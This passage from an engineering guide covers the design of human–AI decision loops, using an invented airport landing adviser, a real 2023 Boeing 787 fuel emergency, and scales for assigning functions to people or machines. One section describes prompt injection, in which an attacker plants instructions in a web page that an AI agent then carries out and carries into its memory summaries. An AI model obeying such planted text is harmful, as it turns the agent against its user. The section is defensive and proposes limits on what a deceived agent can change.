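so in more than four cases out of ten she would be approving something the adviser no longer recommends. To raise the figure to 95%, engineers would have to cut the chance of a change to under half a percent per recalculation. They could instead hold the displayed proposal still while she reads it and interrupt her only if it becomes unsafe. Neither option would come up if the drawing showed a single loop.

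Blaha describes two ways of coupling such loops. In the looser one, person and machine work in parallel, each with its own view of the world, and send each other messages. A message may be delayed until the receiver next observes, and again before it affects a decision. In the tighter one, each party's output is the other's input. This suits work such as managing satellites, where people see the world only through machines, but the joint activity stops if either party is absent. At a shift change, the machine may carry on alone without information that only the departing operator had.

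The landing controller has her own radar display and radio, so her coupling is the looser kind. If a new display showed only the recommended order, she would depend on the adviser for her view of the traffic as well as for advice. Blaha adds that a machine can also be out of the loop, for example when it misses a message from the person and acts on incomplete information. The landing adviser is out of the loop whenever a pilot reports something by radio and nobody types it in.

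Blaha also proposes giving the machine a model of its user. The adviser could then hold back minor changes while the controller is speaking to a pilot. Blaha acknowledges the danger that the machine could reason correctly from a wrong model of the person. For example, it might wrongly assume that a controller who has stopped talking is free to read. The proposal is conceptual, and Blaha reports no experiment.

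Designers can keep drawings like these with their other engineering work. *Applying a Systems Modeling Language Extension to Human–AI Team Design* (Miller and Todd, 2026) describes an extension of SysML, a widely used notation for engineering diagrams, that represents teams of human and AI agents and their interactions.

### Finding failures where the loops meet

Larwood and colleagues use OODA² diagrams to look for failures before anyone builds the system. The team first draws an activity diagram with a swimlane, or parallel strip, for each party, like the columns in the timetable above. It then marks every interaction where an arrow passes from a person to a machine or back. For each one, it works through a list of generic failure modes and rewrites those that apply as failures specific to the system. In the fifth step, it traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

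For information going from a machine to a person, the method offers two sets of questions. One concerns the person's intent: is she using the output as the designer intended, or is there misuse, abuse or disuse? The other concerns the machine's behaviour. Applied to the landing adviser, the questions would be roughly these:

- **Accuracy:** how often is the proposed sequence acceptable?
- **Bias:** do the unacceptable proposals follow a pattern?
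- **Variability:** does the same traffic always produce the same sequence?
- **Stability:** can a tiny change in one radar reading rearrange the sequence?
- **Uncertainty:** does the adviser allow for unreliable inputs, and does it display how sure it is?
- **Robustness:** does performance fall gradually near the edge of the conditions the adviser was designed for?

The paper's own example closely resembles the invented airport. The controller and the software each work out where to insert an unplanned arrival, and the controller then chooses between the two plans. Larwood and colleagues focus on the point where the software displays its recommendation and the controller observes it. They list three specialised failures there: the sequence changes frequently, the recommendation is incomprehensible, or the recommendation takes too much thought to understand. The last two are forms of one generic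 failure, an output that the person can't understand in time.

They trace the effects and causes of an incomprehensible recommendation in most detail. It affects the controller's choice between the two plans. She may ignore it, so the AI contributes nothing, and after several such experiences she may stop trying to understand its proposals at all (disuse). Or she may accept it without understanding it (misuse). They find two possible causes. The adviser may be working with data at the edge of its design conditions, or small changes in the input may keep altering the sequence. An unstable recommendation is therefore both a failure in itself and a possible cause of an incomprehensible one.

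The remedies depend on where in this chain the team intervenes. The adviser could warn the controller when conditions approach the limits it was designed for, though this can be hard to detect, or engineers could design it for a wider range of conditions than they expect. Later in the chain, Larwood and colleagues suggest training, clearer displays and watching for unusual patterns of acceptance. A supervisor would have to look at each controller's record to notice these patterns, because an average can hide them. If five controllers accept every proposal and five accept none, the average acceptance rate is an unremarkable 50%, even though nobody is examining the proposals.

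The only evidence for the method is one partly completed example. Larwood and colleagues don't compare it with existing analyses, so it is unknown whether the method finds failures that those would miss. They present it as an addition to human-factors and safety engineering, where engineers already use methods such as STPA to search a whole control structure for hazards. The method does at least produce specific questions while the design is still cheap to change.

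### The fuel emergency of December 2023

A real emergency inspired the landing example. *Boeing 787-8, G-TUIB* (2025), a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), describes a flight carrying 301 people from Cancun to Manchester on 21 December 2023. Strong winds had created a queue at Manchester, and after holding for about 20 minutes the crew diverted to Birmingham. On final approach, 240 feet above the ground, they received a warning of windshear (a sudden change in the wind) and had to climb away. They had 2,700 kg of fuel left and declared a fuel emergency.

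The radar controller told the 787's crew to expect 25 nautical miles to landing and passed them to a colleague at an extra position, opened that day because of heavy traffic. The second controller put another aircraft first because it was already on his frequency. That aircraft flew through the approach path before settling onto it, which pushed the 787 further out. The 787 flew 53 miles and landed with 1,250 kg of fuel, below its planned final reserve of 1,911 kg.

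The AAIB estimates that the extra distance used about 400 kg of fuel. Without it, the aircraft would have landed with roughly 1,650 kg, still below the reserve. Giving the aircraft priority would not have prevented the shortage, but it would have left the crew more fuel for a second failed approach.

The second controller knew about the emergency because his colleague, sitting beside him, had told him. The airport's investigation concluded that he missed the chance to rearrange the traffic because the situation was complex and his workload high. Taking aircraft in the order they come onto the frequency looks like one of Boyd's practised responses, though the report does not establish what the controller was thinking. Another alert would probably have added little. A ready-made new sequence for the aircraft might have helped, but only if he could grasp it within seconds, so the third failure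 on Larwood and colleagues' list would have mattered most at this moment.

An adviser without access to the radio might have proposed the same order, since it would not have known about the emergency. The drawing needs an arrow from a person to the machine for this information, and somebody has to be able to send the information at the busiest point of the shift. A single button that marks an aircraft as an emergency would be more realistic than a form.

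An earlier part of the same flight shows a plainer fault in the architecture. The crew first wanted to divert to East Midlands, their planned alternative. At 07:31 a controller there told them the airport could not take an aircraft of their size. The controller's assistant had asked Airfield Operations, but the airport's Centre Control Room was in charge of allocating aircraft stands. At 07:36 the control room told the assistant that the airport could take a 787 after all. The controller called the crew at 07:40 and got no answer, and a minute later they had clearance to Birmingham. Afterwards East Midlands made the control room responsible for telling air traffic control which aircraft the airport could accept. On the drawing, the arrow carrying that information to air traffic control would now start at the control room.

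AAIB (2025) classes this account as a correspondence report, which relies wholly or largely on a form completed by the aircraft commander, and warns that it cannot assure the accuracy of the information. Recorded flight data support the distances and fuel figures here, but the controller's own organisation supplied the explanation for his choice.

### Other ways to draw the loop

Engineers who build self-adapting software often use a loop called MAPE-K: monitor, analyse, plan and execute, with shared knowledge that all four steps can read and update. The software monitors its own performance and changes itself. For example, the program running the landing adviser might detect that heavy traffic has slowed its calculations, determine that it is comparing too many sequences, and limit itself to the ten most promising.

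MAPE-K makes two things explicit that OODA leaves vague. The knowledge store is a separate component, so engineers can check what is in it and who may change it. Boyd's diagram spreads knowledge across several parts of orientation. MAPE-K also separates the software that does the job from the software that adjusts it. In the example, the controller should know that the adviser has started to consider fewer sequences, because its proposals may have become worse without looking different. The basic MAPE-K loop has no place for the controller, and *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) addresses this gap.

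Military researchers have altered Boyd's loop for command work. Blaha recounts that in 2005 Brehmer combined it with a model of dynamic decision-making from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. The result, the dynamic OODA loop, includes explicit delays. Boyd's diagram shows no durations, so it looks the same whether an order takes effect in a second or a week.

Delays change what the landing adviser should do after the controller has acted. Suppose, using illustrative times, that she radios a pilot at 65 seconds. The pilot takes 5 seconds to respond, the aircraft 30 to slow down and the radar another 10 to confirm it, so the result appears at 110 seconds. Meanwhile, the adviser recalculates nine times with a gap that still looks too small. Unless the design allows for the delay, the adviser may propose a correction that is already under way. Marking the 45-second delay on the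 drawing helps an engineer see that the adviser needs data on which instructions are still taking effect.

Bryant went further in 2006 and replaced OODA with a loop of critiquing, exploring, comparing and adapting. In Blaha's summary, the commander starts with a model of how events should unfold and looks for information to compare with it. Bryant's loop makes explicit the question of what evidence would show that the current plan is wrong, which OODA leaves to the user. In a landing sequence, that evidence might be the first aircraft to arrive a minute later than predicted.

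### Speed, scale and the difficulty of orientation

In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), James Johnson reports complaints that OODA overemphasizes speed, is too simple and abstract, offers little beyond air combat, and doesn't meet scientific standards such as falsifiability. The loop's military users give the complaint about speed some support. Johnson cites a plan for joint command in which the U.S. Defense Department promises a faster decision cycle than the adversary's.

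Defenders answer that the fault lies with the circle and those who use it. In the INCOSE article, timing is half of the decision step's job, so waiting can be the right choice. Boyd wrote that cycles lengthen at higher levels of an organisation, and that the faster cycles of lower levels have to work within the slower ones above. Blaha adds that people can only think so fast, and that predicting what the other party will do gives the greater advantage.

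The defence is fair to Boyd, but it doesn't help an engineer much. His diagram doesn't include timing or a measure of a good decision, so a landing adviser that gives steady advice and one that gives a new sequence every five seconds could fit it equally well. A designer who uses the diagram still has to add the times and define a good result.

These drawings also become unwieldy as more parties join. At least ten people or units were involved in the fuel emergency: the crew, Manchester's radar controller, Scottish Control, four parties at East Midlands and three controller positions at Birmingham. Ten parties have 10 × 9 = 90 possible one-way links, whereas a pair of loops has two. Boyd's nested rhythms suggest grouping parties into levels, but the mistake at East Midlands happened in a link between units at the same airport. Someone drawing only the crew's and the controller's loops would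 probably have left that link out.

Critics object that nobody can test the OODA model, but Johnson sides with defenders such as Frans Osinga, who regard it as an analogy for how commanders and organisations adapt. Boyd never meant it as a rigorously tested theory. Dove and Yokell claim more boldly that everyone facing an uncertain situation goes through OODA, well or badly. If so, a designer cannot use the loop to predict which of two systems will work better, because both will go through it. The designer can still use it as a checklist, since a checklist only has to be useful.

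Johnson objects to automating the loop, drawing on Boyd's fuller diagram. He argues that observations mean little without the experience, culture and judgement that Boyd included in orientation. Trained models infer patterns from past data, but wars don't closely repeat, and there are hardly any data for some events, such as nuclear crises. For such events, models would have to learn from simulations, and they would be least reliable in the most unfamiliar situations. Limiting AI to low-level tasks would not contain the problem, because small tactical decisions can have strategic consequences. He concludes that more AI in command makes human involvement more important.

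The argument about scarce data is the strongest part of Johnson's case. He contrasts "linear algorithms" with a non-linear world, but the neural networks he discusses are not linear. His claim that machines lack the human ability to infer the best explanation from incomplete facts dates from 2022, and a team should test it on the model it plans to use. He acknowledges that people have biases and tire under stress, but he presents no trial comparing how people and machines orient themselves in the same unfamiliar situation. The case against machines also depends on the task. Aircraft obey the same physics every day and airports have years of landing records, so the adviser's ordinary predictions are much better supported than forecasts of a nuclear crisis. A storm that diverts many aircraft to one airport is closer to the situations Johnson has in mind.

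The simple circle obscures all of this because its "orient" box looks no harder to automate than its "observe" box. Engineers can fill the "observe" box with better sensors, but for "orient" they need to know which parts of the controller's understanding the model lacks and how she will notice when those parts matter.

### Observations from untrusted sources

*Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2025) raises a different difficulty. It concerns AI agents, which are models that use tools repeatedly to pursue a goal. An agent goes round the loop many times and reads web pages, messages and files along the way. According to the paper, traditional OODA analysis assumed that inputs and outputs could be trusted, but agents bring untrusted actors inside the loop. An attacker can write an instruction into a web page, and an agent that reads the page may carry it out. Security researchers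 call this prompt injection.

The weakness arises because language models receive the user's commands and text from a stranger's web page in one sequence of tokens, or pieces of words. Raghavan and Schneier, quoted in *21st October 2025* (Willison, 2025), argue that nothing in this sequence marks which tokens have authority. If designers put markers around trusted text, attackers can copy them. A planted instruction can also persist, because an agent that summarises its history may carry the instruction into the summary. If engineers erase the agent's memory, they lose useful context too. An attack on one observation can therefore distort orientation in every later cycle.

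Raghavan and Schneier also see a deeper limit: "AI must compress reality into model-legible forms" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, 2025). At the invented airport, a pilot's strained voice might worry the controller, but the adviser would receive at most a number in a fuel field. Raghavan and Schneier propose integrity at every stage as the remedy, so that designers can rely on what goes into the agent, how the agent processes it and what comes out.

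Boyd's defenders could fairly reply that his loop never assumed honest inputs. He advised creating confusion and mistrust in the enemy's mind, and Blaha cites later work that identifies the interval between an opponent's action and his next observation as a good time to disrupt him. But deception now requires little. A pilot who picks up an enemy broadcast may believe it but is unlikely to mistake it for an order from his own commander, whereas an AI agent can mistake an ordinary email for an instruction from its user.

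Raghavan and Schneier are pessimistic about filters, but engineers can also limit what a deceived agent can do. The landing adviser is fairly safe while it reads only radar tracks and structured flight plans, although false data could still mislead it. The risk grows if engineers add a language model to read weather notices or typed messages from airlines. They could let the model fill in a few fixed fields, such as wind speed, and give it no way to change the landing sequence. A planted sentence could then produce a wrong wind speed but not a new landing sequence. If the display showed the source of each value, the controller could check the wind against the airport's own instruments.

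## Assign each function to a person, a machine or both

A drawing of the decision loops gives the design team a list of functions, but it doesn't settle who should perform each one. The team can decide this one function at a time, in five steps:

1. Rule out what the law, the available time or a lack of ability forbids.
2. Rate how much harm an error would do and whether anyone could undo it.
3. Compare how well the person, the machine and the two together perform the function.
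4. Choose a level of automation.
5. Record the reasons.

The team starts with the steps that take the least effort. For example, if a controller would have only two seconds to approve an action, the team doesn't need a trial to find out how good her approvals would be.

### Rule out what cannot work

Suppose the invented airport's regulator allows only licensed controllers to instruct pilots. The adviser then cannot take over that function, however accurate it becomes. A rule that requires a human override is less restrictive, because it excludes only designs in which nobody can intervene.

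Time limits usually rule out people rather than machines. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) puts the lag between a person's nerves and muscles at about half a second, and notes that people struggle to hold focused attention for more than 20 to 30 minutes. Reading and judging take much longer than moving a hand. If the controller needs 40 seconds to assess a proposed sequence and the newcomer must turn within 30 seconds, she cannot approve the sequence in time, so that function cannot be assigned to her.

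She also has to be available when needed. The robotaxi company Waymo employs fewer remote helpers than it has cars, which works as long as few cars need help at once. INCOSE's *A Decade of AI and Systems Engineering* (2026) reports that a power failure in San Francisco stalled many of the cars at the same time. A design team should therefore check that enough people will be available during the busiest hour it expects, rather than during an average hour.

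Ability is harder to check, because a trained model can do well in tests and then fail on slightly different data. *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (2023) warns of a "latent functionality gap", which arises when engineers assume that the AI can do more than it can. People then have to fill the gap unexpectedly, perhaps without the time or resources. For the landing adviser, the team would look for such gaps in strong winds, with rare aircraft types and when a runway closes. It would also check what information the adviser never receives, such as the pilots' radio messages.

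### Rate the harm and whether anyone can undo it

Mistakes in some of the remaining functions would do much more harm than in others. If the adviser highlights the wrong aircraft on the screen, the controller can ignore it. If it puts two aircraft in the wrong order, she can swap them back until she has told the pilots. After a pilot has turned, the controller can give a new instruction, but she can't recover the fuel already burned. If two aircraft come too close together, there may be no time to correct anything.

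The rating can depend on timing as well as the function. Changing the landing order may cause no problems when the aircraft are 50 miles from the runway but serious ones when they are five miles away. A team that gives "sequencing" one rating for the whole flight would require either too much approval early on or too little later.

Doing nothing and rejecting good advice can also be mistakes. The team needs to rate them separately, because the value of a human check depends on how they compare.

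### Do people and machines do better together?

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two performed better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

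Much depended on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI (g = −0.54). One of the pooled papers shows both patterns, with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time in each task:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
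| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgement over the machine's. This is a plausible explanation for the pattern, but the experiments did not test it.

The type of task also mattered. Tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, as the landing controller does, showed a loss (g = −0.27). Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain of 0.19, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the analysis provides little evidence about other ways of dividing the work. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. They showed an average gain of 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

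Later evidence has mostly confirmed the overall finding. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, so the loss might have been fading. But the same team found it again in an update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026). Combinations beat people alone by 0.53 across 1,955 results, but fell short of the better of the person or the AI by 0.35 across 171. The confidence interval for this loss (−0.52 to −0.18) overlaps the earlier one, so the update doesn't show that combinations have become worse. Researchers rarely check for the loss, since fewer than 9% of the results include a test of the AI on its own.

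Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) offer a more hopeful reading of the 2024 data in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They argue that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn when the AI was reliable. The typical participant attended one session, had no practice, judged about 30 cases and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback on outcomes.

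When Berger and colleagues split the results, combinations with AI explanations but no feedback did worse than the better party (g = −0.31). Combinations with both tended to do better (g = 0.3), but this estimate is based on only 24 results and its interval includes zero. None of the experiments compared the same task with and without feedback, so another difference between the studies could explain the finding, which Berger and colleagues call correlational.

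That is still a good reason to show controllers how their choices turned out. Aircraft land within minutes, so the airport could tell a controller at the end of her shift how the sequences she accepted compared with the predictions. She would have to learn from simulations what would have happened under the sequences she rejected.

The results in both meta-analyses vary too much to predict from either average how one airport will fare, so the team has to compare the controller alone, the adviser alone and the two together on the same traffic. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes further questions for teams of scientists and AI that also apply here, such as which party has information the other lacks, and whether each should form a judgement before seeing the other's. A controller who sketches her own order first is less likely to be swayed by the adviser, but doing so takes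 up most of the time the adviser was supposed to save.

### How a human check can add errors

A simple calculation shows how a competent reviewer can make a good machine's results worse. Suppose the adviser makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 are wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones and puts them right, but she also overturns 3% of the correct ones and replaces them with something worse. (All the numbers are illustrative.)

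If she reviews everything, she catches 12 errors and misses 8, but she also overturns 0.03 × 980 = 29.4 correct recommendations. That leaves about 37 errors, nearly twice the 20 the adviser made by itself.

Now suppose she reviews only the 100 recommendations the adviser is least certain about, and these contain 14 of the 20 errors. She catches 8.4 of those errors and overturns 0.03 × 86 ≈ 2.6 correct recommendations. The six errors among the other 900 go through unreviewed.

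| Arrangement | Machine errors left | Correct recommendations overturned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Review everything | 8 | 29.4 | 37.4 |
| Review the 100 least certain | 11.6 | 2.6 | 14.2 |

Selective review gives the fewest errors, for a tenth of the work. But the total treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Let a missed machine error cost R times as much as a wrong overturn. Compared with no review, full review removes 12 machine errors and adds 29.4 wrong overturns, so it pays if

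R > 29.4 / 12 ≈ 2.5.

If a missed error could bring two aircraft too close together and a wrong overturn only delays one aircraft by two minutes, R is far above 2.5 and full review is clearly better than none. Full review is better than selective review only if R exceeds about 7.5, because reviewing the remaining 900 cases catches another 3.6 errors but adds 26.8 wrong overturns.

The same reasoning works for any group of recommendations. If p is the share that are wrong, h the share of errors the reviewer catches and f the share of correct recommendations she overturns, review pays when

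R > f(1 − p) / (hp).

With h = 0.6, f = 0.03 and both kinds of error equally harmful, review helps only if p is above about 4.8%. The uncertain group in the example has an error rate of 14% and the rest a rate of 0.7%, so it helps to review only the uncertain group. If engineers cut the adviser's errors from 20 to 5 per thousand, a missed error would have to do about ten times as much harm as a wrong overturn for full review to be worthwhile. The reviewer is no worse than before, but she has fewer errors to catch and more correct recommendations to overturn by mistake.

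The team can change the other numbers as well as R. Requiring the reviewer to give a reason before overturning a recommendation might make her do it less often. If f fell from 3% to 1%, full review would leave about 18 errors, slightly fewer than no review. If reading 1,000 recommendations tired her more than reading 100, her catch rate under full review would be lower than the 60% assumed here.

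### When selective review fails

Selective review depends on the machine being more uncertain when it is wrong. If its uncertainty were unrelated to its errors, the 100 selected cases would contain only about two errors. The reviewer would catch 1.2 of them and overturn 2.9 correct recommendations, leaving about 22 errors in total, more than with no review.

Changing conditions can disrupt the division of work between people and a machine even when the machine judges its own uncertainty perfectly. In a paper for INCOSE, Aditya Singh and Zoe Szajnfarber simulated 21 ways of combining people and AI to guide a vehicle through a minefield. In one, the AI classified each stretch of road as clear or mined and referred cases to a person when its confidence was low. In another, a person approved or redid the AI's classifications. The simulated AI did better on sand, and the simulated people did better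 on grass. To represent fatigue, the simulation reduced people's accuracy slightly with every decision.

On larger maps, having a person classify or approve everything became riskier, while the AI working alone stayed steady. When the terrain changed, results shifted most under referral and approval, and least when people worked alone or consulted the AI only when they themselves were unsure. Neither of these last two arrangements was the fastest or the safest on every terrain.

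These results depend on assumptions about accuracy and fatigue, so they don't show how real operators behave. The simulation also assumed that confidence exactly matched accuracy, but real models are often wrong when their confidence is high. It does show that the best arrangement for the conditions a team tested can be a poor choice when conditions change. At the airport, somebody would have to review a sample of the adviser's high-confidence recommendations too, or a new kind of error could go unnoticed for as long as its confidence stayed high.

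### Scales of automation

Between "the controller does it" and "the adviser does it" there are many intermediate arrangements, and engineers use scales to name them. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's has ten levels:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
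| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

The landing adviser is at level 4, because it suggests a sequence and leaves the rest to the controller. Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens if she doesn't respond. At level 5 the system waits for her approval, while at level 6 it acts unless she objects in time. If she has 10 seconds to object and spends 15 talking to a pilot, the level 6 system acts before she has looked at the screen.

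The scale mixes who makes the decision (levels 2 to 4) with how the computer carries it out and what it tells the person (levels 5 to 9). In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens partly addressed this problem by assigning a separate level of automation to each of four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action.

In *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy* (2003), NASA engineers Proud, Hart and Mrozinski matched the four stages to Boyd's OODA loop and described eight levels separately for each step. Van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO named these levels in *Designing by Degree* (2026), because people find a bare number hard to discuss. The table shortens NASA's descriptions and adds TNO's names.

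| Level | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Human | Person gathers all data | Person analyses and interprets | Person ranks the options | Only the person can act |
| 2 Operated | Person leads, computer as backup | Person leads, computer as backup | Person ranks, with the computer as a tool | Person acts, computer as backup |
| 3 Informed | Computer shows everything, unfiltered | Computer leads the analysis, person interprets | Both rank; the person's ranking counts more | Computer acts after approval |
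| 4 Task delegation | Computer shows everything and highlights what is relevant | Computer analyses and predicts, person interprets | Both rank; the computer's ranking counts more | Computer acts unless vetoed within a preset time |
| 5 Play delegation | Computer shows filtered data | Computer interprets, person as backup | Computer ranks and shows all results with reasons | As level 4, but the time depends on the context |
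| 6 Goal delegation | Computer filters, prioritises and displays | Computer interprets and shows all results | Computer shows a shorter list with reasons | Computer acts and informs; person can override afterwards |
| 7 Mission delegation with veto | Computer shows only that it is working | Computer shows results only in certain contexts | Computer shows a shorter list without reasons | As level 6, but it informs only when the context requires |
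| 8 Mission delegation | Computer shows nothing | Computer shows nothing | Computer shows nothing | Computer acts and allows no intervention |

Reading down a column shows what the person loses at each level. Under "Decide", the machine stops giving reasons for its list at level 7, and without them the person can hardly judge whether the list is good. The same number means different things in different columns. Proud and colleagues point out that a 5 for acting and a 5 for orienting differ in cost and required training.

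### NASA's way of choosing a level

Proud and colleagues also wanted a method for choosing a level while a spacecraft was still being designed. Designers, programmers and operators answer 35 questions about each function, mostly on a five-point scale. The answers produce two limits, and the team uses the lower one.

The trust limit reflects how far people could rely on the automation. Raters consider, for example, how likely unforeseen situations are, how well a person could understand the function, whether a person overriding it would have a better answer, and whether the same inputs always give the same output. The cost/benefit limit reflects whether the automation is worth building. It depends on the time available, the danger to crew and vehicle, the amount of software required and how tedious the task is for a person.

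An early version combined everything into one number. The engineers split it because a function can score well on one side and badly on the other. They applied the revised method to 137 functions of a planned spaceplane:

| Function | Trust limit | Cost/benefit limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring for an abort on the launch pad | 4.00 | 7.38 | 4.00 |
| Deciding on an abort on the launch pad | 5.84 | 6.50 | 5.84 |
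| Selecting a landing site | 4.09 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Diagnosing the effect of a degraded system in orbit | 4.71 | 2.88 | 2.88 |

The lower limit shows engineers where to work next. To automate the pad-abort monitor further, they have to test it and show that it works, while for the diagnosis function they would have to make the software cheaper or more useful. Functions used during ascent averaged about 5.5 and those used in orbit about 4.2, which is expected because decisions during ascent may have to be made within a fraction of a second.

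The individual scores deserve less confidence. Proud and colleagues had not yet calibrated the scoring, so a 5 from the questionnaire did not necessarily match a 5 on the scale. They recommended using the results only to compare functions. Another reason for caution is that 29 of the 30 "observe" functions received a trust limit of exactly 4.00, although they ranged from checking consumables to monitoring for an abort. The scoring formula, rather than the raters' answers, probably produced that number.

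A trust limit also has a weakness, which is that users can distrust a tool for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In the engineers' own example, users distrusted a tool that rated landing sites with a single number because they were used to something else. Training could raise the limit without making the software any safer, and a polished display might do the same. The danger with a trained model is that people will trust it long before they have evidence that they should. A team that borrows the questionnaire today would do better to replace the opinions with measured error rates wherever it has them. NASA kept the function-by-function approach, and *Methodology for prototyping increased levels of automation for spacecraft rendezvous functions* describes a later version for its Crew Exploration Vehicle.

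### A mixed design for uncrewed boats

The Dutch researchers tried out their named levels on a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. They first designed two interfaces that each used one level throughout. At level 4, the automation proposed tasks and the operator chose among them. At level 6, the operator set goals, the automation carried out what it ranked best, and she could intervene afterwards. Two naval operations experts worked through a scenario that began with little urgency and ended with an acute threat.

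Neither level was clearly preferred in every situation, so van Tuijn and colleagues combined them:

- **Observe:** the system filters and prioritises detections, and the operator can call up the details (level 6).
- **Orient:** the system proposes an interpretation and explains it (level 6), but the operator can still see the unfiltered picture (level 4).
- **Decide:** the system ranks possible actions and gives reasons, and the operator can add an action of her own (mostly level 4).
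- **Act:** routine manoeuvres, such as keeping the boats out of each other's way, happen automatically (level 6). Actions that affect safety or could escalate a conflict go to the operator first (level 4).

The last item applies the rating of harm and reversibility directly, and it would suit the landing adviser too. But the design requires the operator's approval for critical actions in one place, and in another allows them to go ahead when a visible countdown runs out. The researchers class level 4 as "in the loop", although the automation proceeds if the operator doesn't choose in time. If nothing should happen without a person's approval, the end of a countdown does not count as approval. Otherwise, a distracted operator could authorise an escalatory action by failing to respond.

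Two further experts evaluated the mixed design. The paper's abstract says that expert evaluation "confirmed" that mixed designs fit real conditions best, but its conclusion says that the claims about the mixed design still need full evaluation. The conclusion is right, because two experts are too few to confirm the claim. Even if both preferred the design and were a random sample of naval experts, the share of all naval experts who prefer it could be as low as √0.05, or about 22%, at 95% confidence. The first two experts saw different interfaces, so personal taste could also explain a difference in how the designs were judged.

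Small evaluations are better at finding problems than at proving that a design works. If a display feature confuses one operator in three, there is a 56% chance that it will confuse at least one of two experts, and an 80% chance with four. Van Tuijn and colleagues learned from their small evaluation that neither uniform level suited the whole scenario. To find out whether operators make better decisions with the mixed design, they would have to test many more people and measure their decisions rather than ask for their opinions. They also list mode confusion as a disadvantage of the mixed design, since an operator may lose track of which actions are automatic.

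### The objection to sliding scales

Jeffrey Bradshaw, Matthew Johnson and other researchers who study teamwork with machines object to levels more fundamentally. A scale from all-human to all-machine implies that whatever the machine gains, the person gives up. In joint work, both can do more at once, and each depends on what the other knows and does. A more capable machine may need more communication with people because they have more to coordinate. A level also describes who has authority, but not what each party must see, predict or be able to change. Cummings recounts a similar criticism from the U.S. Defense Science Board, that the scales focus on exclusive roles and neglect collaboration.

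The bird experiment gives the critics some support. People and AI together identified 90% of the birds, more than either alone, which is hard to picture as a point between the two. The adviser's level also doesn't show whether the controller can tell it about a fuel emergency, since one level 4 system might allow this and another might not.

Defenders reply that nobody meant the scales as strict design rules. Cummings calls the scales imperfect but says they help engineers picture the range of possible designs and give them a language for comparing those designs. Rating each stage separately also answers part of the objection, because the whole system no longer has to fit one position on the scale.

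This defence is convincing but incomplete. Software has to do something definite when the controller doesn't respond for ten seconds, and the team decides what by choosing between levels 5 and 6. The critics are right that joint work needs more than this decision. A design team can use levels to specify authority, and the arrows on its loop diagrams to specify what information the person and the machine must exchange. If it uses only the levels, it will probably discover during operation which exchanges it left out.

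### Cummings's alternative

Cummings prefers to start with the kind of thinking a task requires. She adds expertise to the three kinds of behaviour that the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen distinguished.

| Behaviour | Example from flying | Her advice |
|---|---|---|
| Skill-based: practised, almost automatic responses | Holding height, heading and speed | Best candidate for automation, if the sensors are reliable |
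| Rule-based: following a procedure | Finding and applying the checklist for an engine warning | Possible candidate, if the rules are established and tested |
| Knowledge-based: reasoning from an understanding of the situation | Choosing to land on the Hudson River in 2009 after losing thrust | Let the computer organise and filter information for the person |
| Expertise: judgement built up under widely varying conditions | Handling a failure with the experience of many earlier ones | Leave it to people, with the computer's help |

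Uncertainty increases towards the bottom of the table, and Cummings gives it as much weight as the type of behaviour. Driving is largely skill-based, but it is hard to automate where the sensors can't reliably identify what is on the road. The Hudson landing involved more than one kind of behaviour. The captain decided where to go, while the aircraft's flight-control system worked out the best gliding speed and helped to hold it.

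Unlike a scale, the scheme shows that the landing adviser's function can require different kinds of reasoning as traffic changes. Fitting one more aircraft into light traffic is mostly rule-based, because spacing rules and arrival times nearly determine the answer. When a storm sends ten aircraft to the airport at once, the same function calls for knowledge and perhaps expertise. The team could allow the adviser more authority in light traffic, but it would then have to decide how the level of authority should change during operation.

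Parts of the scheme are out of date. Cummings wrote that computers could not yet do knowledge-based reasoning, and she cited a program that recognised cats in unlabelled images with 15.8% accuracy as a recent breakthrough. Trained models have since gone well beyond that limit, so engineers should not use the right-hand column to decide what to automate in 2026. The scheme also lacks a way to measure uncertainty, and two engineers could easily place the same task in different rows.

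Her questions have held up better than her answers. She asks whether the sensors can supply everything a trained person would notice, whether the situation is uncertain enough to need supervision, and whether people can make up for weak sensors or weak reasoning without being overloaded. She also reports an experiment in which one operator supervised several robots searching for targets. Letting the operator coach the automation improved results by up to 50% compared with letting it run alone. Coaching differs from approving finished answers, which is the arrangement in most of Vaccaro and colleagues' data. A controller might likewise tell the adviser which aircraft needs priority and let it work out the rest. The team should test that design alongside the one in which the controller accepts or rejects each sequence.

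### Record the choice and its reasons

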